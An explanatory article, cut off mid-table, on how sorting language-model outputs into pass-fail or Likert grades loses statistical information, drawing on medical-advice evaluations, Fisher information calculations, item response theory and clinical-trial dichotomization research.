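# Information lost when graders sort model behavior into pass-fail or Likert categories

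## How a grader turns model behavior into a category

Developers test a language model by giving it tasks and grading the results. The grader may be a person, a short program, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. The grader then reduces an answer of several hundred words to "pass", "fail" or "4 out of 5". Coarsening means recording a quality that varies by degree in fewer categories than a grader could tell apart, and dichotomizing is coarsening to two categories, such as pass and fail. Physicians coarsen blood pressure readings into diagnoses of hypertension, and biostatisticians have shown that coarsening can hide real differences and sometimes distort comparisons. Evaluators of language models coarsen the quality of a text or a finished task, and it is not obvious how much of the medical lesson applies to their work.

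*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested language models on cases based on real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment, with her next dose due in two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised the physician to cancel the dose, involve the oncologist, refer her urgently to an allergist, and attempt desensitization only where intensive care is available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose with premedication and a slower infusion, and warning the patient about the high risk of a worse reaction.

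A third answer, invented for illustration, cancels the dose and calls in both specialists but leaves out the symptoms that should send her to an emergency department. A strict grader limited to pass or fail will fail both the dangerous answer and this nearly adequate one, and pass the excellent one. The two failures form a tie, meaning they have the same grade, and nobody who reads only the record can tell them apart. A developer who replaced the model behind the dangerous answer with the model behind the nearly adequate one would see no change in the pass rate.

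In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians marked 888 chatbot answers, nearly all from late 2024, as "Acceptable" or "Problematic". "Problematic" covered advice that could harm a patient, but also missing facts and confusing writing. Readers can separate the unsafe answers from the other problematic ones only because the physicians also tagged each fault. The problematic share ranged from 21.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude to 43.2 percent for Meta's Llama, while the unsafe share was 5 percent for Claude and 13 percent for Llama. So most of the problematic answers were not unsafe in the physicians' view.

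### The formats in use

The same physicians rated every answer from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale whose steps need not be equal in size. The three melanoma answers might receive 1, 4 and 5, which would break the tie.

A rubric breaks the judgment up instead. It is a list of stated requirements, or rubric criteria, against which the grader checks the output one at a time: does the answer cancel the dose, does it involve an allergist, does it name the warning symptoms? Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which give a score to each of several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, which ask only yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, is of the atomic kind, with 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations. That makes about ten per conversation,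 and ten equally weighted yes-or-no answers can add up to eleven different totals, so a rubric can be coarse in each part and fairly fine as a whole. (Whether the breaking-up improves the grading is a separate matter, on which experiments disagree.)

Combining the results of several graders may lose the detail they provide separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes two common ways to combine them, requiring every grader to pass or requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold. Either rule reduces the separate results to a single pass or fail.

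In practice, graders score in steps even when the scale is continuous. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, asked five LLM judges to score the harm in medical answers anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge with the finest scoring used 28 distinct values, and the two coarsest used 7. One of those two gave 0, 0.2 or 0.5 for 98.5 percent of its scores, so it was effectively using a three-point Likert scale.

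All these formats are single grading, in which the grader looks at one output at a time. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs and picks the better one. Three comparisons would put the melanoma answers in the right order, including the two that got the same pass-fail grade. They would not show whether any of the three was good enough to give to a physician, because the grader would still pick a dangerous answer over a more dangerous one.

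### The underlying score and its cut-offs

Statisticians have a standard model of how grades arise. Behind each grade they assume an underlying score, a continuous quantity that the grader senses but does not write down, and a set of cut-offs, the points at which one category ends and the next begins. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, set the model out for researchers who work with questionnaires. A scale with K grades needs K − 1 cut-offs: four for a five-point scale, one for pass-fail. Write S for the underlying score and c₁ < c₂ < … for the cut-offs. The grader gives grade k when

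cₖ₋₁ < S ≤ cₖ,

and if F(x) stands for the share of outputs with an underlying score of at most x, then the share that receives grade k is F(cₖ) − F(cₖ₋₁).

Nobody observes S, so its unit is arbitrary. The usual choice is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In Syiem and Velloso's example, 10 percent of the grades are 1s, which puts the lowest cut-off at −1.28, because a tenth of the curve lies below that point. Another 15 percent are 2s, which puts the next cut-off at −0.67. If a better model moves the whole curve up by half a standard deviation and the cut-offs stay where they are, the share of 1s falls from 10 to about 4 percent and the share of 2s from 15 to about 8. An analyst works backward, estimating the size of the shift from the change in the shares. With pass-fail, the analyst has only one share to work from, and each grade shows only which side of the cut-off an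 output fell on. How much precision is lost depends on where the cut-offs lie and how many there are.

The model does not assume equal steps, which is much of its appeal. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports estimated cut-offs for ratings of language models' diagnostic reasoning on a scale from 1 to 9. Grade 5 covers 0.96 units of the underlying score, while grade 2 covers 1.53 and grade 8 covers 1.41. Raters therefore had to see a larger change to move through the grades near the ends of the scale than through the middle. An ordinary average of the grades treats all these steps as equal.

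It does assume that outputs lie on a single line from worse to better. Medical answers fit this assumption imperfectly. When Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's judges scored seven kinds of harm separately, no two kinds had a correlation above 0.68. A simple comparison also assumes that a new model shifts the curve without changing its spread.

The assumption most often in danger is that the cut-offs hold still. If one grader is stricter than another, or grows stricter in the course of a day, the grades fall exactly as they would for a worse model. Analysts can allow for this if several graders have rated the same outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses such a model for ratings of summaries, fitted separately to human and LLM graders:

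log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being graded, and τ is the threshold between grades c and c + 1. A summary may get a low grade because it is poor (low θ) or because the grader is severe (high ρ).

A deeper difference from medicine is that a "fail" usually has no instrument reading behind it. A physician who writes "hypertensive" has usually measured a blood pressure, which exists whether or not anyone categorizes it. The underlying score of a model's answer is itself a judgment, the one a careful grader would give if the form had room for it. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible clinical actions on a nine-point scale, which is about as careful a procedure as the field has, yet they still call the harm ratings subjective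 and the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". A finer scale recovers a finer judgment along with its noise. Medical results on the information lost to categories therefore apply to model grading only to the extent that the finer judgment would have been worth having.

### Natural binaries, bare categories and scores cut afterwards

What a category hides depends on what existed before the grader wrote it down.

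Some outcomes are binary, such as whether a numerical answer matches the reference or whether a reservation exists in the airline's database after a booking task. A pass-fail grade records these outcomes without losing information. Code that passes its tests may still be barely readable, so code quality needs its own grade, and Anthropic suggests grading it in addition to the tests.

Often, though, the quality being graded comes in degrees and the grader records only a category. The physicians did this when they chose between "Acceptable" and "Problematic", and so does an LLM judge that answers yes or no when asked whether an explanation is clear. The grader may well have noticed that one answer failed narrowly and another badly, but the form doesn't record the difference, and recovering it requires grading the outputs again.

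In other evaluations, an analyst sorts fine-grained scores into categories after the grading is done. Wu and colleagues did this with their nine-point ratings. They counted actions rated 7 or higher as ones the model should recommend, actions rated 3 or lower as ones it should not recommend, and the rest as equivocal. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa took the median of their five judges' scores for each kind of harm and flagged an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4. That threshold is disputable because the judges' instructions described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable, but the scores were saved, so anyone who prefers 0.5 can recount the critical answers.

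This is the only one of the three situations in which the lost detail can be recovered by calculation alone. Even here, the file may contain less detail than it appears to. When a judge's reply did not contain a usable number, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's software prompted the judge again in simpler terms. As a result, 1,751 of the 99,715 scores began as "low", "medium" or "high", and no finer score exists for them. The software stored "high" as 0.4, exactly at the cut-off.

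### Power, reliability and validity

Three properties decide whether a set of grades is any use, and coarsening can affect each of them.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of tasks of a certain kind and its successor passes 80 percent. If each model attempts its own random sample of 50 tasks, a standard significance test at the 5 percent level will detect the improvement about 20 percent of the time. With 500 tasks each, it will do so about 96 percent of the time. Large differences take far fewer tasks to detect, which is why Anthropic advises early-stage teams, whose changes tend to have big effects, to begin with 20 to 50 tasks. Grades that discard information reduce power, as a smaller sample would.

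Reliability is the extent to which repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. If two physicians read the same melanoma answer and one passes it while the other fails it, the grade depends on the physician as well as the answer. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Draelos and colleagues assigned each question to a single physician, so their data can't be used to measure how often a second physician would have disagreed. Reliability also depends on what counts as the same result. Wu and colleagues counted three ratings as concordant if they were within two points of each other. By this standard, their experts agreed on 95.5 percent of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though they mean that omitting the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively.

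Validity is the extent to which a grade measures what it is meant to measure. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's system flagged as critical an answer that diagnosed typhoid fever in a girl just back from Indonesia. Four of the five judges scored the answer's informational harm between 0.5 and 0.7, which is fair agreement, but they were quite possibly wrong. The girl's symptoms match a textbook case of typhoid, and the researchers concede that the flag may be a false alarm. No physician had checked the scores.

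*Rating the Raters* (2026) found that on several rating items the estimated thresholds of the scale were in the wrong order, a sign that some of the grades were not working as successive steps. The LLM judges still agreed closely with one another on most items. Naturally pass-fail grades can have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution.

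### Average quality and the frequency of crossing a limit

Evaluators use the same grades to measure both how good outputs are on average and how often an output crosses some limit, and the two measures can rank sets of outputs differently. In the study by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, a single model answered questions from several medical datasets. Its average score for informational harm, which covers false, outdated or incomplete content, was 0.159 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, and 0.132 on MedMCQA, a set of entrance-exam questions, so the PubMedQA answers were worse on average. But about 2 percent of them reached the limit of 0.4, compared with 8 percent of the MedMCQA answers. This is because nearly all the PubMedQA answers had some small fault, while many of the MedMCQA answers had none and a minority were bad.

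Which ranking is better depends on what the reader needs to know. A hospital worried about injuries will care about the 8 percent. It wants to know how often answers cross a limit, so a cut-off loses no detail it needs, provided that the cut-off sits at that limit and graders are reliable near it. A developer who wants to know whether last week's change made answers a little better needs the average, with grades fine enough to show a small improvement.

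Averaging grades has its own difficulty, because someone must decide how much each step is worth. Wu and colleagues report both a frequency and an overall score. The frequency is the share of cases in which a model's advice could do severe harm, which ranges from 2.9 to 24.6 percent depending on the model. The overall score is weighted so that a severe error counts as much as 24 mild ones and a moderate error as much as 8. They chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable at nearby weights, which is a sensible reason but not a clinical one. An average of Likert grades also contains weights, because it implicitly treats every step as equal.

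The strict pass-fail grade in the melanoma case is a poor way to answer either question. Even the nearly adequate answer fails, so the failure rate overstates how often the advice is dangerous, and a model can improve a great deal without changing the pass rate.

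## What mathematics says a cut-off costs

If the underlying score follows a bell curve and the grader reads it without error, the information lost to a cut-off can be calculated. Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang did this for clinical trials in *Consequences of dichotomization* (2009), and their result also applies to non-medical scores. The loss of information about average quality is smallest, at 36 percent, when half the outputs pass. In that case, it takes about 157 pass-fail grades to estimate the average as precisely as 100 scores would. When 99 percent of outputs pass, the loss is 93 percent.

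### From the score to the grade

"Information" here means Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. If each of n independent observations carries information I, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/(nI), and in large samples the best estimates come close to that limit. To calculate I, a statistician takes the logarithm of the observation's probability, finds how fast it changes as the unknown quantity changes, and takes the variance of that rate. An observation is informative if a slightly different value of the unknown quantity would have made it much more or much less likely.

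The unknown here is m, the mean of the underlying score S over all the outputs a model might produce. Assume that the standard deviation is known and use it as the unit of measurement. The calculation needs two standard functions. The height of the bell curve at x is

φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π),

and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x, which is the share of outputs that score less than x standard deviations above the mean.

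If a grader writes down S itself, the logarithm of its probability density is −(S − m)²/2 plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to m is S − m, which has a variance of 1. So each continuous score carries one unit of information, and the average of n scores has the usual variance of 1/n.

Now let the grader record only whether S exceeds a cut-off c. Write u = m − c for the distance from the cut-off up to the mean. An output passes with probability Φ(u). Let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the logarithm of the probability of the grade is

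Y log Φ(u) + (1 − Y) log[1 − Φ(u)].

The slope of Φ is φ, and u rises one for one with m. The expression above therefore changes with m at the rate

φ(u) [Y − Φ(u)] / {Φ(u) [1 − Φ(u)]}.

Only Y varies from output to output, and its variance is Φ(u)[1 − Φ(u)], as for any coin flip. Multiplying that variance by the square of everything that stands around Y gives the information in one pass-fail grade:

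R(u) = φ(u)² / {Φ(u) [1 − Φ(u)]}.

The full score carried one unit of Fisher information, so R(u) is also the relative efficiency, the share of that information that remains after reducing the score to pass-fail. With the cut-off at the mean, u is 0 and R(u) is 2/π, or about 0.637.

The same formula follows from a more practical problem, in which an evaluator estimates the mean from a pass rate. With 100 outputs and a true pass rate of 50 percent, the observed rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Near 50 percent, moving the mean by 0.1 standard deviations moves the pass rate by 4 points, so an error of 5 points in the rate becomes an error of 0.125 standard deviations in the mean. Averaging 100 continuous scores gives an error of 0.1 standard deviations. Dividing this smaller error by the larger one and squaring the result gives 0.64 again. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*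 (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) derives the formula this way for networks of sensors that can each send only a yes or a no.

| Pass rate | Distance u from cut-off to mean | Information kept | Pass-fail grades worth 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 58% | 174 |
| 84% | 1.00 | 44% | 228 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 34% | 292 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 22% | 447 |
| 97.7% | 2.00 | 13% | 763 |
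| 99% | 2.33 | 7% | 1,394 |

The curve is symmetric, so a test that 16 percent of outputs pass keeps 44 percent of the information, the same as a test that 84 percent pass. Between pass rates of 30 and 70 percent, moving the cut-off changes the amount of information kept very little.

All this loss comes from coarsening each output's score separately. Kipnis and Duchi also consider someone who sees all n scores before recording anything and may write down only n bits (yes-or-no digits) in total. In large samples this person loses nothing, because they can average the scores first and then record the average to many decimal places. An evaluator can therefore safely round the final figure in a report, but rounding each grade before averaging loses substantial information.

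### Why a saturated test measures average quality so badly

At a pass rate of 99 percent, a sample of 100 outputs estimates the pass rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a fifth of the error at 50 percent. But moving the mean quality by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the pass rate by only about a quarter of a point. The standard error of the estimated mean is therefore 0.37 standard deviations, three times what it is at 50 percent. Nearly every output passes, and a pass doesn't show how far the output was above the cut-off, so almost all the evidence about the mean comes from the one output in a hundred that failed.

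This matters because many tests of language models have reached that end of the table. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest observed on it. The study examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. Older benchmarks were somewhat more often saturated than new ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

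The extreme case is a perfect score. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the language model Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question on an official American law school admission test correctly, and most other frontier models scored between 92 and 99 percent. The test had 77 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 96 percent would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In the formula, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a mean 1.8 standard deviations above the cut-off or any higher mean.

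Law school questions have right answers, so there is no cut-off in the usual sense for an evaluator to move. The difficulty of the question takes its place. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models answers to tests, makes this exact. In the simple version that Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, start from, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

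P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information about θ in one right or wrong answer is a²P(1 − P). It is highest when the model has an even chance, at θ = b, and it goes to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Information adds up over tasks, so a benchmark with an average of 99 percent consists mostly of tasks that contribute almost nothing. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found a large share of such tasks in its data, with the share largest for the weakest and the strongest models.

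The obvious remedy is to move the cut-off or choose harder tasks. Kipnis and Duchi prove that no fixed rule for turning each score into a yes or a no can reach an efficiency of 2/π for every possible mean, because the best cut-off depends on the mean that the evaluator is trying to estimate. They also prove that a single adjustment is enough to reach 2/π in large samples. The evaluator can grade a first batch with a guessed cut-off, estimate the mean, move the cut-off there and grade the rest. Further adjustments bring no improvement, since 2/π is the ceiling for any scheme that records one bit per output. The two batches no longer have comparable pass rates, so the evaluator has to report estimated means instead. Where the cut-off marks a limit that matters in itself, such as severe harm to a patient, moving it would change what the evaluation measures.

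Evidence on choosing tasks by their information is mixed. Balkır and colleagues pick each new task to suit the current estimate of a model's ability. With 2 percent of the evaluations, their rankings correlated at 0.75 with rankings from the full set, 0.13 higher than with randomly drawn tasks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* instead tried a fixed list of the 50 tasks with the highest estimated information. Ranking models by accuracy on these tasks worked slightly worse than on 50 random ones, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 respectively. The fixed list probably didn't help because a task that is informative about a middling model is nearly useless for the best ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) similarly reports that even a task with a high value of *a* carries little information when its difficulty is far from the model's ability.

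Saturated tests may still hold information that the grades have dropped. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) looked at which wrong options models chose on multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that the full answer carried on average 101 percent more Fisher information about ability than right-or-wrong scoring did. Pass-fail grading can therefore lose information even when the outcome is naturally binary. The grade fully records whether the answer was right, but a model that falls for a subtle wrong option is probably better than one that picks an absurd one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies a similar idea to transcripts, examining whether differences in how models solve tasks they all pass can predict which models will do well on harder ones.

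### How many more outputs an evaluator needs

Suppose two models differ by 0.2 standard deviations in average quality. An evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. With continuous scores and a separate random sample for each model, the usual formula gives

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 outputs per model.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Dividing by R gives the number of pass-fail grades. With the cut-off at the mean, the evaluator needs about 616 outputs per model. That rises to about 895 at a pass rate of 84 percent and about 5,470 at 99 percent.

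Dividing by R is an approximation that treats the height of the bell curve as constant between the two models' means. For small differences, the error is negligible in the middle of the curve. If one model passes 50 percent of the time, a model that is better by 0.2 standard deviations passes 57.9 percent, and a direct calculation from the two pass rates gives 617 outputs. At higher pass rates, the approximation gives too few outputs. If the weaker model passes 84 percent of the time, the stronger one passes 88.5 percent, and the direct calculation gives about 970 outputs, while the approximation gives 895. If the weaker model passes 99 percent, the direct calculation gives about 6,800.

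*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that, with the same power and significance level, the planned study needed 796 observations per condition to detect a rise from 50 to 57 percent. If passes and fails of this kind came from cutting a bell-shaped score in the middle, the rise would correspond to a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, and about 505 continuous scores per condition would have been enough. The ratio is again close to π/2. Medical researchers who use binary outcomes enlarge their samples, but not by enough, according to the trial data in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026).

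These calculations give each model its own sample of tasks. Most evaluators instead give both models the same tasks and look at the difference on each one, which removes the variation due to task difficulty. Pairing helps both kinds of grading, but it helps continuous scoring more. If the two models' scores on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, continuous scoring needs about 196 tasks to detect the difference of 0.2, half as many as before. Pass-fail grades with the cut-off at the mean have a correlation of only one third, because the cut-off hides part of what the scores share, so the evaluator needs about 411 tasks. Relative efficiency falls from 64 to 48 percent, so the well-known figure of 36 percent understates the loss in the most common design for model evaluation.

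### Three grades, five grades, and grades nobody uses

The derivation extends to a scale with any number of grades. An output falls in a given category with probability p, the area under the curve between its lower and upper cut-offs. If the mean rises slightly, the category gains outputs across its lower cut-off and loses them across its upper one, so p changes at the rate φ(lower) − φ(upper), with both cut-offs measured from the mean. The information in the grade is the sum, over all the categories, of

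[φ(lower) − φ(upper)]² / p.

For the lowest and highest categories, the outer cut-off is infinitely far away, so φ is zero there. With two categories, the sum reduces to R(u).

In this expression, [φ(lower) − φ(upper)]/p is the average underlying score of the outputs in a category, measured from the overall mean, so the sum is the variance between categories. Because the total variance is 1, the information lost is the variance within categories, meaning the differences among outputs that are tied. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while retaining as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. His criterion was in effect the variance within groups, as Eubank (1982) explains in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*. Eubank adds that the normal is the only distribution extending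 over the whole number line for which Cox's problem and the problem of estimating the mean have the same solution. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, trace the same mathematics through work on order statistics, the classification of cases and tests for trend.

Factories can sort machined parts into size groups with a step-gauge more cheaply than they can measure each part. *Optimal Grouping Criteria*, a chapter of Steiner's thesis on quality control, calculates where the gauge's steps should go. The table compares those best cut-offs with cut-offs that put an equal share of outputs in each category.

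| Number of grades | Information kept, equal-sized groups | Information kept, best cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 81% |
| 4 | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 90% | 92% |
| 6 | 92% | 94% |

The first few added categories recover most of the lost information. Going from two categories to three recovers nearly half of what pass-fail loses, and ten grades on a scale of five well-placed categories carry more information about the mean than nine exact measurements. Beyond that, doubling the number of categories cuts the remaining loss to about a third, and eventually to a quarter as scales become very fine. With ten well-placed categories the loss is little more than 2 percent, so under this model there is no reason to ask a grader for a score out of 100.

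The best cut-offs make the middle categories larger than the outer ones. For five grades, they lie 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which gives shares of roughly 11, 24, 30, 24 and 11 percent. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* explains that smaller outer groups are more extreme. Equal-sized groups are only two points worse, but hardly any evaluator will come that close to either arrangement.

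Graders do not spread their grades evenly. On a five-point scale, a grader who gives only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, is in effect grading pass-fail and keeps 64 percent of the information. If 2 percent of the grades are instead scattered over the three lower grades, the share rises only to 69 percent.

A scale loses more information when grades crowd at the top. Suppose that 80 percent of outputs get a 5, 15 percent a 4, 3 percent a 3, and 1 percent each a 2 and a 1. By the formula, the scale keeps 52 percent of the information, well below what a pass-fail grade keeps with its cut-off in the middle. Recording only whether each output deserved a 5 would keep 49 percent, so distinguishing among the four lower grades adds almost nothing. If 95 percent of outputs get a 5, 4 percent a 4 and 1 percent a 3, the full scale keeps 23 percent and recording only the 5s keeps 22 percent.

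These figures assume that the analyst weights the grades in the best way, but most evaluators take the ordinary average. With five equal-sized groups, the ordinary average keeps 89 percent of the information instead of 90. In the example with 80 percent 5s, it keeps 48 percent, slightly less than counting the 5s, because the rare 1s and 2s add more noise than information. An evaluator therefore gains nothing by replacing pass-fail with a five-point scale if nearly everything gets a 5 and the evaluator reports the mean grade.

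A five-point scale protects well against a misjudged cut-off. If the five grades start with the best cut-offs and models improve until their mean has risen by one standard deviation, the scale still keeps 84 percent of the information, while a pass-fail grade with its cut-off at the old mean keeps 44 percent. After a rise of two standard deviations, the figures are 56 and 13 percent. Eubank mentions that Gunnar Kulldorff, who studied grouped data in the late 1950s, had already found such estimates fairly robust to wrong guesses about where the mean lies. Language models improve every few months, so this protection may be a better reason for evaluators to use several grades than the gain from 64 to 92 percent when the scale is designed.

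### Curves that are not normal

These percentages are for a normal distribution, and those for other distributions can be higher or lower. For the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal but has heavier tails, the relative efficiency is 3p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That is 75 percent with the cut-off in the middle, 40 percent when 84 percent of outputs pass, and 3 percent when 99 percent pass.

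If scores follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, a pass-fail grade with its cut-off at the median loses no information about the center of the curve. The best estimate of that center is the sample median, and finding the median requires knowing only which side of a point each score falls on. An evaluator who collected continuous scores and took their ordinary average would do worse, with half the efficiency of the pass-fail grades. The pass-fail grade quickly loses information as the cut-off moves away from the median. It keeps 19 percent of the information at a pass rate of 84 percent, and 1 percent at a pass rate of 99 percent.

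Whether coarsening loses at least 36 percent of the information depends on the shape of the distribution and on what the analyst would have done with the finer scores. The damage at extreme pass rates, however, appears in all three distributions and is somewhat worse in the two with heavy tails.

A continuous scale can also lose information near its ends. When most outputs score above 0.95, a judge who scores from 0 to 1 may have trouble separating them, just as a pass-fail grader does when most outputs pass. Balkır and colleagues build this into their model of continuous scores. If μ is the expected score on a task, they let the scores vary around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k is 1 for a pass-fail grade and smaller for a more precise score. Leaving out a secondary term, the information about ability is μ(1 − μ)/k, which shrinks toward both ends of the scale as it does for pass-fail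 grades. In eight of their nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, k was below one half, so by this formula each continuous score carried more information than two pass-fail grades with the same average.

### One cut-off cannot separate the mean from the spread

The derivation assumed a known standard deviation. Without that assumption, a pass rate can't separate the mean from the spread, because it depends only on the distance from the cut-off to the mean *in standard deviations*. A pass rate of 84 percent fits a model whose outputs average one point above the cut-off with a standard deviation of 1, but it also fits one whose outputs average two points above with a standard deviation of 2. If the rate then rises to 97.7 percent, the average distance may have doubled or the standard deviation may have halved, and collecting more pass-fail grades won't show which. Continuous scores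 easily distinguish the two cases, which matters for any comparison in which one model is more erratic than the other.

In principle, two cut-offs, which make three grades, are enough to estimate both the mean and the spread, because they give two shares from which to calculate the two unknowns. The best positions depend on what the evaluator wants to know. *Optimal Grouping Criteria* shows that a cut-off at the mean, the ideal position for estimating the mean, gives no information about the spread. The best single cut-off for estimating the spread is about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, but it keeps only 30 percent of the information about the spread and works only if the mean is known.

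A scale with several grades allows a reasonable compromise between measuring the mean and measuring the spread. With four grades and cut-offs at the mean and 1.25 standard deviations on either side, the scale keeps 87 percent of the information about the mean and 63 percent of the information about the spread. The best four-grade scale for the mean alone keeps 88 percent of the information about the mean, only one percentage point more. With five grades, the compromise keeps 91 percent for the mean and 74 percent for the spread. An evaluator who cares about consistency as well as average quality should therefore define the top and bottom grades more strictly, so that fewer outputs receive them.

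### When counting passes is the better choice

Sometimes the evaluator wants the pass rate itself, as the hospital worried about injuries does. Continuous scores are still useful here if the formula's assumptions hold. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes the method. The analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation from the continuous scores, then calculates what share of a curve with those values lies beyond the cut-off. Every output contributes to the estimate, including those far from the cut-off.

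If the curve really is normal, this is much more precise than counting. Counting is 64 percent as efficient as the calculation when half the outputs pass and 39 percent as efficient at a pass rate of 97.7 percent. At 99 percent the figure is 27 percent. (These shares are higher than the 13 and 7 percent in the first table because here the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation too, and errors in it matter most in the tails.)

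However, the accuracy of the calculation depends on the assumed curve. Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang, who otherwise call dichotomizing harmful, accept it as reasonable for estimating a probability of this kind when the assumed distribution is very different from the true one. As the sample grows, the count approaches the true probability whatever the shape of the curve. An estimate based on the wrong curve stays wrong even with a large sample, though it looks more certain.

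Fitting a single bell curve to scores can badly underestimate rare harms when a model produces two kinds of output. Suppose that 98 percent of a model's answers have scores centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the other 2 percent are much worse answers centered on −6 with the same spread. If severe harm begins at −4, the true share of harmful answers is almost exactly 2 percent. An analyst who fits one bell curve to all the scores will find a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 1.31, and will conclude that 0.15 percent of the answers are harmful, about thirteen times too few. Counting the harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 will turn up about 20, which puts the rate at 2 percent with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Counting does require a large sample, because with 50 answers the count will be zero more than a third of the time.

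## What medical research found when it categorized measurements

The minimum loss of 36 percent applies to measurements that follow a bell curve, and researchers can make up for it by recruiting more patients. The biostatisticians Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell checked whether they do. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, van Zwet's account of the study, covers 21,435 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews of medical treatments. Of these, 7,224 trials (34 percent) had a continuous outcome and 14,211 (66 percent) had a binary one. The binary trials were larger on average but still had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results.

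These counts alone can't show how much of the gap comes from dichotomizing, because the two kinds of trial may differ in other ways. For example, a trial that counts deaths may test a treatment with a smaller effect. Van Zwet and colleagues write that in many cases the binary outcome came from cutting a continuous one, a practice called responder analysis, in which patients who improve by a set amount count as responders and everyone else counts as a non-responder. Researchers could have avoided the loss only in those trials, because a trial that counts deaths has no finer measurement to use.

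The three estimate the loss by comparing the power of a standard test of two proportions with that of a test on the underlying measurements. If 45 percent of control patients and 55 percent of treated patients respond, for example, the means differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A trial that counts responders needs about 390 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, while one that analyzes the measurements needs about 250.

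The method assumes that some transformation, such as taking logarithms, gives both groups a normal distribution with the same spread. A reader of the post objected to the assumption of equal spread. If both groups have a mean of 0 but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2, then 31 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second fall below a cut-off of −0.5. With about 440 patients per group, a test of proportions will probably detect that difference, even though the means are equal. Van Zwet replied that whether to call this an error is partly a matter of opinion.

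*Using a dose-finding benchmark to quantify the loss incurred by dichotomization* (2020) used parameters from real trials in several areas of medicine to calculate how many patients continuous and binary outcomes would each require to choose a dose with the same precision. The calculation changed only the type of outcome, which avoids the problem of comparing different trials. In most scenarios, the continuous outcome required 70 to 75 percent as many patients as the binary one, and in some it required half as many.

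### What a finer outcome lets a trial detect

Medical researchers often express a binary result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. If a drug lowers the chance of severe pain from 20 to 11.1 percent, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the odds ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a trial that can detect a ratio of 0.65 can detect a smaller effect than one that can only detect a ratio of 0.5 or lower.

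If 20 percent of control patients have an event and researchers record only whether it happened, a trial with 347 patients per group has about a 90 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.5. The table shows what researchers could learn from the same patients by recording the outcome differently.

| Categories | Shares in the control group | Detectable odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80%, 20% | 0.500 |
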